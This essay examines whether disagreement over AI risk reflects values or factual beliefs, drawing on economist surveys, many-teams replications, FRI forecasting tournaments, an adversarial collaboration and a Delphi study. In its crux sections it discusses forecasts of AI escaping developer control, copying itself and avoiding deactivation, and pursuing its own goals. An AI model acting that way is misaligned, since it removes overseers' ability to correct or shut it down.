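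Estimates did matter for some policies. Economists who thought that state funding of schools would raise test scores were more likely to favor it, and their estimates explained 24% of the variation in support, compared with 11% for values. Estimates of how much of the pay gap between men and women comes from discrimination also helped predict opinions on affirmative action. Even so, Fuchs and colleagues concluded that policy positions were usually more closely related to values than to estimates.

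### Can people report their values separately from their beliefs?

The survey's main weakness is that an answer about values may partly reflect a belief about facts. Someone who thinks that redistribution badly damages the economy may say that efficiency matters more than equity, even though they would gladly help the poor if doing so caused little damage. Fuchs and colleagues discussed this objection and doubted it, but found it difficult to devise a conclusive test. They also noted that people may want redistribution because they expect it to reduce crime or keep families together, and whether it has these effects is also an empirical question.

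When respondents had to suppose that redistribution had no side effects on the economy, their average support for it rose from 56 to 69 among labor economists and from 53 to 71 among public economists. So some of the resistance to redistribution came from beliefs about its side effects. A survey on AI could partly separate values from beliefs in the same way, by asking people how they would weigh a delay in development that reduced the risk by a stated amount.

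Respondents could also interpret the estimate questions differently. Fuchs and colleagues had considered the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% of households a simple matter of fact, then learned that respondents could reasonably include or leave out pensions. Such differences add noise, which weakens correlations, but they probably don't explain the whole result. Even if only half of the variation in labor economists' estimates reflected real differences of opinion, the correlation of 0.19 would rise only to about 0.27 (0.19/√0.5), half the correlation for values.

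A more serious possibility is that the survey covered the wrong facts. An economist may oppose a higher minimum wage because of its effect on prices or small firms, but the survey had no questions about those effects. Much of the variation in policy opinions remained unexplained, particularly in public economics, and beliefs that nobody measured may account for some of it. This would be the same mistake the pollster made with Dana, whose doubts about whether a precaution would work looked like a difference in values.

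To check whether question order influenced the answers, Fuchs and colleagues reversed the order of the policy and estimate questions in a random half of the labor questionnaires. The order made a significant difference to only one question. Respondents were less likely to support higher welfare payments to poor families if they had just answered the estimate questions.

The survey also gives some reason to hope that research can settle disputes. Most of the economists' estimates varied widely, and many respondents were too sure of theirs. For a typical question in labor economics, 41% of respondents' 95% confidence intervals left out the average estimate. Estimates of the effect of unions on wages varied less, with half of them between 10% and 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credited this to the work of the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who had spent many years working out why different studies of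 unions got different results.

### The same data in the hands of 71 teams

Values and estimates may be correlated partly because researchers' values affect the evidence they produce. Testing this requires giving researchers with different values the same data. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke did this in an experiment published in 2022. They had 158 researchers in 71 teams analyze whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy before they learned which hypothesis they would test.

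The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams got the same set of numbers. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. But when Breznau later reanalyzed the data with the economist George Borjas, they found that pro-immigration teams tended to report that immigration increases support for social programs, and anti-immigration teams tended to report the opposite (Borjas and Breznau, 2026, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*). Nearly 12% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with about 3% of the pro-immigration teams'.

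Borjas and Breznau explained the conflict with the 2022 result by noting that the earlier analysis compared teams while holding their choices of method fixed, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants by their share of the population or by yearly arrivals. If researchers' views affect their results through those choices, holding the choices fixed hides the effect, just as comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide the effect of smoking on lifespan. Borjas and Breznau found that combinations of five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of team.

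Other participants also anonymously rated each team's method without having seen that team's results. The moderate teams scored higher than both the pro- and anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau pointed out that reviewers may simply have preferred conventional methods, which could still be wrong.

The result is fragile. Only nine of the teams were anti-immigration, and the average estimates of the two camps hardly differed until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. Such an adjustment compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category drops out. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, found that this had excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. They called this a coding error, and when they corrected it,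 the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that the effect was insignificant in 81 of the 84 models they tried.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was false, and they stood by their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) added that their critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one wanting, which might itself be a bias. In the original article's own set of 883 models, 88% showed an effect. But *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, pointed out that the article counted results as significant at a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%, and that the reply went as far as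 20%. The post doesn't treat significance thresholds as a good test in any case, and adds that even a weak estimate is some evidence for the direction of an effect, provided that nobody has selected it.

It is also unclear which finding a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the post about the 84 models observed that some libertarians favor immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare programs. The reanalysis gives only weak evidence that the teams' values influenced their results. There is much stronger evidence that skilled people can draw different conclusions from the same data, since that evidence does not depend on how anyone classifies the teams. If the concerned and the skeptics separately analyzed the same set of AI incidents, they might well disagree for reasons that have little to do with what they want.

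### Experiments that change only the conclusion

Comparing people with different values can't isolate the effect of those values, because values and beliefs can share a cause. Experimenters can't assign values at random, but they can randomly vary the evidence that people see. Borjas and Breznau describe an early experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, who asked psychologists to review a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscript had two versions, identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had higher well-being. Finseraas and colleagues got a similar result from Norwegian researchers who reviewed a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups.

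In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries whether they agreed with various statements, and randomly varied the named author. They concluded that economists show both ideological bias and a bias toward authority.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. American adults saw a small table of numbers and were asked whether it showed that a skin cream worked or, in another version, that a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, and participants had to compare proportions to find the right one. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate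 liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least numerate. Attempts to replicate this wider gap among the most numerate have had mixed results.

*The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) argues that much of the evidence of this kind fits two explanations equally well. One is motivated reasoning, in which people process information so as to reach a conclusion they want, and many people have read these experiments as direct evidence of it. The other is unbiased updating from different priors. Someone who wants only the truth will also trust a study less if it contradicts what they already have good reason to believe.

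Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that student activists have higher well-being, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a manuscript's method is sound. A sound method gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is right half the time. If the manuscript reports higher well-being, the chance of that result was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% with a sound method and 50% with an unsound one. By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer should now be 62% confident in the method. If it reports lower well-being, the chances were 18% and 50%, and the reviewer's confidence should fall to 26%. The reviewer's confidence in the same method therefore depends heavily on its result, even though the reviewer doesn't want either answer to be true. A colleague who started out undecided about activists would stay 50% confident in the method either way.

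The same reasoning applies to Javdani and Chang's experiment, because an author's name is some evidence about whether a statement is true. It also applies to part of Kahan's experiment. His participants had to say what the numbers showed, and the correct answer did not depend on anyone's opinion of gun control. But people have good reason to recheck a calculation that gives a surprising answer, and those who are good with numbers are more likely to find any mistake.

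An experimenter can try to tell the two explanations apart by first asking participants how probable they think the claim is and how much they trust the source, then calculating how much an unbiased person with those beliefs would shift their view. Another option is to pay a random half of the participants for correct answers. Payment changes what people want without giving them new information, so different priors alone would be unlikely to make the gap between the two sides shrink. If payment does bring them closer together, some of the original gap came from their wishes or from a lack of effort.

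### What a convincing result would look like

If values drove the disagreement, the results would resemble the answers on the minimum wage, and values would still be linked to policy opinions when the researchers added more factual questions. If hopes and fears also shaped people's estimates, those with different values would change their estimates by different amounts on seeing the same evidence, even when the researchers accounted for their priors and their trust in the source.

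Measuring people's values before they know the topic, as in the immigration experiment, makes it harder for them to adjust their answers to fit their position. A survey on AI would also need a separate question about how well people expect a policy to work. The dispute over the four missing teams is a reason to publish the analysis plan, including how to classify participants, before anyone sees the data.

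Fuchs and colleagues noted that they had not asked what kind of information would change economists' views on policy. The most useful addition would be an experiment that gives a random half of a group new evidence about AI risk and compares how far its estimates and its policy opinions move. If the estimates fell by half but support for a precaution did not change, the support probably did not depend on the estimates.

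Even then, the researchers would have to measure support on a fine scale or choose evidence strong enough to move people's risk estimates past their thresholds. Evidence that lowered Ana's estimate of the risk from 10% to 5% would not change whether she supports the safety test, because her threshold is 2%.

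## Whether forecasts converge when evidence and arguments are shared

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, has twice brought together people with high and low estimates of AI risk and given them time, money and reasons to persuade each other. Both times, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. The conclusions we can draw from this depend on who took part and how much they could have learned in the time they had.

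### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers gave participants incentives both to predict accurately and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

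*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the AI experts' median estimate was a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, but the difference was much larger for AI. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, experts put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at 20% and superforecasters at 9%, and few participants changed their views despite the incentives.

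The organizers could not score forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so they instead scored how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their accuracy may reflect good judgment, but it may also mean only that they knew better what other participants believed.

Critics suggested that the participants had not really engaged with each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander argued that many of them had barely met the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb those arguments in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird recalled that comments and chat messages became less frequent as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought people were underrating AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine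 learning expertise. He admitted that he had not been ready to explain his own view because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed with it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished were unusually willing to spend months on such questions.

Of the tournament's shorter-range questions, 38 have since resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three questions about language models' scores on standard tests, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 21.4% for MATH (competition problems), 25% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 43.5% for QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

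These results amount to likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is about 17, but this overstates the evidence because the same advances in language models raised all three scores. The results also bear only indirectly on how dangerous AI is. In 2022 the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI but still disagreed about extinction. A superforecaster could accept that AI will advance much faster than expected and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

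### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up that addressed the critics' main complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The figures below come from the original report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues. A peer-reviewed article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

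FRI recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

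The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. They began each call by summarizing each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 calls. The skeptics also received a reading list on the case for concern, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

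| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Almost all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, even though the reading list and question sessions were for the skeptics.

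The skeptics showed no clear trend. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The group's median estimate rose slightly while its mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to move up or down, independently of the others, all six would have moved in the same direction only 1 time in 32.

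But the six did not change their forecasts independently, because several were reacting to the same news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six cited that response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% because the EU and the US now seemed somewhat likely to adopt useful regulation.

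Of the other three, one had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet FRI's definition of the former, and one gave no reason. Only the first of these changes looks clearly like the effect of an argument, so the debate itself may have closed even less of the gap than the table suggests.

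The political news could affect the two sides differently without any difference in values. Someone who expected governments to ignore the danger learns much more when they take it seriously than someone who expected them to do so. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangers from advanced AI.

### How the gap changes with the question

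FRI also asked the two groups about outcomes other than existential catastrophe, and their forecasts for some of these were much closer. The table gives each group's median estimates, and the last column divides the concerned group's odds by the skeptics' odds.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | about 210 |
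| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | about 47 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | about 1.6 |

Part of the original gap therefore comes from how hard the skeptics think it would be to kill the last few people. Another part comes from timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

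This pattern is hard to explain if the concerned are just more fearful. A generally gloomy person should give higher estimates of every bad outcome, including those that take centuries, but the groups' estimates on the thousand-year question were close. The agreement could be an accident, though, because people who have no idea what will happen in the next thousand years may all guess something like a third.

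### What little movement can and cannot rule out

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that their study was moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because they haven't engaged with each other. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, though a few participants complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Still, it seems very unlikely that either group was missing a well-known fact that would have changed its mind.

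Several explanations remain once simple ignorance is ruled out. Rosenberg and colleagues wondered how much of people's belief comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from factors unrelated to truth, such as motivated reasoning. Different values alone can't explain a gap between estimates of 25% and 0.1%, but hopes and fears could still be keeping the estimates apart.

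These explanations are harder to tell apart because FRI picked participants for their strong disagreement and their ability to defend their positions. A superforecaster who had written a careful case for a tiny probability in 2022 had already considered many of the objections, and an AI safety researcher had probably heard the case for optimism many times. Such people are less likely to change their forecasts than a typical researcher, who may have thought about the question for ten minutes and settled on 5%.

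The groups were also small. The median of 11 people is the sixth-highest answer, so one participant's change of mind can move it. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) and the most worried skeptic (2%) almost agreed, although the groups as a whole were far apart.

There was also no comparison group of similar people who made the same forecasts in April and May 2023 without taking part. The concerned might have become less worried by the same amount without the debate, just from following the news. Showing the arguments to a random half of a group, as in the experiment proposed earlier for surveys on AI, would separate the two effects.

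The biggest limitation is that evidence about 2100 arrives slowly, and eight weeks is a tiny part of the 77 years between 2023 and 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that a skeptic with a credence of 0.1% could not consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, a skeptic at 0.12% should see at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%, so staying put is almost exactly what an unbiased skeptic would predict.

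The concerned participants' forecasts have more room to change. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 75% chance of no catastrophe, in which case their estimate will eventually fall to nearly zero. But most of that fall would come only as years passed safely, or as researchers showed that they could control powerful systems, so little of it could happen in two months, whatever the participants wanted to be true.

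The result is therefore like the earlier example, where a gap that lasted several weeks was almost as likely under one explanation as under the other. It gives more reason to doubt that sharing arguments will settle the dispute soon, but it hardly changes the relative odds that the dispute comes from values, priors or different readings of the evidence.

### Forecasts from the expert panel, 2025–2026

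If forecasts fail to converge because evidence arrives slowly, researchers need to follow forecasters for years. In 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts and written reasons from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel doesn't have the camps debate each other, so any convergence would have to come mainly from events.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divided the variation in expert forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed, for example by giving a wide range, and the differences between experts. Across all questions, each made up roughly half of the total. The typical expert was therefore about as unsure as experts were divided, a much milder disagreement than one between two camps that are each certain they are right. But most of these questions concern nearer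 and more measurable things than catastrophe, such as whether AI will help solve a famous problem in mathematics by 2040.

In the ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert estimates from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

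| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% for a similar catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about AI progress. The 2026 figure was slightly lower even in the rapid scenario, although AI had advanced faster since then than the 2022 experts expected. This doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's included specialists in existential risk, who were probably more worried to begin with. To see whether opinions have changed, the Forecasting Research Institute has to ask the same people the same question again. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it did so, in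 the eighth round, with a question about the effect of AI on society by 2040.

Experts and superforecasters in the ninth round gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates than experts for outcomes that would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. Their higher estimate for smaller disasters makes it unlikely that they are simply complacent about AI.

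The forecasters' written reasons explain part of the difference. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to act. This is an empirical disagreement about how institutions respond to a warning, and any smaller disasters will provide evidence about it.

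### A Delphi study in three rounds

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, used a more structured way of sharing opinions called a Delphi study. Experts answer questions anonymously, which is meant to stop them from deferring to famous colleagues. They then see how the others answered and why, and can revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

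The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. From the second round on, the experts saw comments from other participants and charts of the group's earlier answers.

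Experts in a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they do now. This is far above the 1% that FRI's panel gave for 2030 even with rapid progress, but the two studies define catastrophe very differently. The Delphi study would count a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

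Saeri and colleagues did not publish the spread of severity estimates for each round, so their paper does not show whether the experts moved closer together. They have released their data, but two things complicate the comparison. The questionnaires for later rounds already contained each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. A fifth of the experts also did not finish, and if those with extreme views were more likely to leave, the spread would shrink without anyone changing their mind.

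After three rounds, the experts still disagreed a great deal. Their typical estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about risks like cybercrime, which have past cases to start from. In the comments on AI systems with their own goals, some experts thought that current kinds of AI could not have any. Others thought a disaster was unlikely but would be fast and enormous if it happened.

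Saeri and colleagues considered disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk to be largely about evidence, because better evidence could in principle resolve it, but they considered disagreement about who is responsible for preventing a risk to be largely about values. For instance, whether someone thinks the companies that supply computing power should answer for harms caused by other people's AI systems depends on how much blame they assign to distant causes. Saeri and colleagues did not classify the disagreement about catastrophe as either, and attributed it to the lack of past cases to calibrate against. They suggested that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not, but the 2023 adversarial collaboration left a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

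## Conditional forecasts as a test of whether the disagreement is empirical

The participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their forecasts in eight weeks, but they said what would change them. Together with the organizers, they proposed about 250 candidate cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions about events that could happen by 2030. They asked every participant how likely each event was, and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happened. If the two sides disagree only about what AI will do in the next few years, they should give similar probabilities of catastrophe when they assume the same event happens.

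### The three parts of a forecast

Call the catastrophe U and the event C. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not-C) × P(U given not-C)

Two people can differ over P(C), P(U given C) or P(U given not-C). Ana and Carl, who put the risk at 18.4% and 2.5% in an earlier example, differed only over P(C), the chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control before 2030. If Carl accepted Ana's 60% for an escape, he would arrive at her 18.4%, so their disagreement is empirical.

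Now suppose Carl puts the risk at 3% if a system escapes and 1% if none does. If he accepted Ana's 60% chance of an escape, his overall estimate would be only 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1%, or 2.2%. Most of the gap remains, so escapes are not their crux. This does not show that their values differ, because every number in the formula is a probability and none reflects how bad Ana and Carl think a catastrophe would be. Carl may expect governments to react quickly to an escape, or think an escaped system could do little damage, and a question about either might close the gap. He may also not want to believe in the danger, and the formula can't rule that out.

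Some condition will always close the gap between optimists' and pessimists' forecasts, because if C is the catastrophe itself, everyone has to put P(U given C) at 100%. But the closer an event comes to the catastrophe, the less time anyone has to learn from it, so FRI looked for events that could happen by 2030.

### What it means to suppose an event

People can make a conditional forecast in two ways. In an "all else equal" forecast, they consider only what the event would cause. In an "all things considered" forecast, they also consider what the event would reveal about the world. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% and thinks that compulsory safety tests would cut any risk by a third. All else equal, their forecast given such tests is 10%. But they may also think that governments will require tests only if AI becomes alarming enough to put the risk at 30%. All things considered, their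 forecast given tests is 20%, which is higher than their original 15% even though they think the tests would help.

FRI's wording let participants consider either the event's own effects or everything the event would reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants did the latter, so the answers don't show whether participants thought an event would itself be good or bad.

FRI asked whether, in some year up to 2070, global output would be at least 15% above its previous peak. Of the 22 participants, 10 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, 8 thought it would make one less likely, and 4 saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was doing so much useful work. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Xander added that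 humanity would by then have survived at least a year alongside very advanced systems.

Both camps were split over the growth. Six of the concerned found it reassuring and five found it alarming. Among the skeptics, two found it reassuring, five found it alarming and four thought it irrelevant. If the camps differed only in temperament, we might have expected the concerned to find it alarming and the skeptics to find it reassuring.

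The camps did disagree about whether the growth would happen. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics, and the lowest concerned forecast (15%) was above the highest skeptical one (11.2%). But this disagreement explains very little of the gap in risk estimates. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.5% with the growth and 0.1% without it, so a skeptic with those views who accepted the concerned group's 43% would raise their overall estimate only to about 0.27%.

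### Measuring how much a question matters

An event that would completely change someone's mind is not much of a crux if it will almost certainly never happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted the size of each change by how likely it was. To measure size they used the log score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If news moves a forecast from q to p, and p is correct, the expected improvement in the score is

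K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The value of information of a question is the improvement the forecaster can expect from learning the answer:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × K(P(U given not-C), P(U))

Someone who puts the risk at 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would put the risk at 28% if this happened and 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the two values of K are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

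The question about shutdown has about 2% of the maximum VOI that any question could have for this person. That maximum is 0.217, the VOI of an infallible prediction of whether the catastrophe will happen. It depends on how unsure the person is. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and 0.0034 for someone who gives it a 0.1% chance, who by their own estimate has very little left to learn.

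Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But K is larger for the change from 15% to 18% (about 0.0015 against 0.0002). It is larger for the change from 0.1% to 0.2% only as a share of its maximum (about 5% against 0.8%), so the shares are the fairer way to compare the two groups.

The second measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether a question would bring two people closer together. It starts from the disagreement D between their forecasts a and b, which is K(a, b) + K(b, a). This simplifies to

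D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

D therefore grows with both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of the odds. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [g × D given C + (1 − g) × D given not-C]

Here g is a compromise estimate of P(C), calculated by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds and converting it back into a probability. Resolving the question should narrow the disagreement if the VOD is positive (a convergent crux) and widen it if the VOD is negative (a divergent crux).

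### Blake and Yael

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues formed all 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair, by share of disagreement the question closed, was a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

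Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, so g is 22.17%.

| | Weight | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| The evaluators find the abilities | 22.17% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| They do not | 77.83% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

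FRI asked participants to estimate the risk if the event happens, and calculated the risk if it doesn't (the bottom row) from their other answers. Yael's figure for that row is (22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685, or 19.4%.

The expected disagreement is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466. That is 5.3% less than 0.493, and Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, presumably from unrounded forecasts. They applied this percentage, which was calculated on a logarithmic scale, to the gap of 22.7 percentage points to get an expected gap of 21.48 points, and so the published reduction of 1.2 points. Weighting the gaps in points directly gives 21.66, a slightly smaller reduction of 4.6%.

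The best question FRI found would close about a twentieth of the median pair's disagreement. Counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, it was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was the most convergent for more than 7 pairs.

The expected narrowing also depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael expects almost no narrowing, because her forecasts given a finding and given no finding must average out to the 22.9% she holds now, and Blake will barely move whatever happens. Blake thinks a finding is less likely than she does, so he expects her to end up at about 21.1% (0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%), which would narrow the gap by 1.8 points. The published 5% is a compromise between the almost zero narrowing she expects and the roughly 8% he expects.

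So the two would converge mainly because Yael would worry less if the evaluators found nothing. If the evaluators found the dangerous abilities, both would worry more, and the gap between them would widen to 30 points.

### Exchanging probabilities of the event

Blake and Yael can also use each other's figure for P(C) to see how much of their gap comes from it. Blake's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.200% to 0.204% with Yael's 31.5%, and Yael's would fall from 22.9% to 21.1% with Blake's 15%. Either way, more than nine-tenths of the gap would remain, because they disagree mainly about how high the risk would be if C happened and if it didn't.

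The group medians show the same thing. In the ten-minute version of the question, the median chance of a finding was 40% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics' median risk was 0.25% with a finding and 0.15% without one, so accepting the concerned group's 40% would raise their estimate only from about 0.15% to 0.19% (0.4 × 0.25% + 0.6 × 0.15%). The concerned group's median risk was 20% with a finding and 12% without one, so accepting the skeptics' 1% would lower their estimate from 15.2% to about 12.1%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different people.

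The hour-long version leaves more room for agreement. After more thought, and with slightly different wording, the median skeptic put the risk at 1% given a finding and 0.1% without one. The median concerned participant put it at 25% given a finding. The gap would still be 24 points, but the odds ratio would be about 33, down from 330 at the start of the project. Whether that counts as convergence depends on the decision at stake. Someone who supports a precaution at any risk above 0.5% would support it at 1% but not at 0.1%.

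It also shows that the skeptics' estimates can change. Moving from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. Starting from 0.1%, two independent pieces of evidence that strong would bring a skeptic to about 9%, and a third to about 50%. Real warning signs would not be independent, and the skeptics thought each one very unlikely. But FRI never asked about several cruxes happening together, so its results don't rule out that a combination would close much more of the gap than any single crux.

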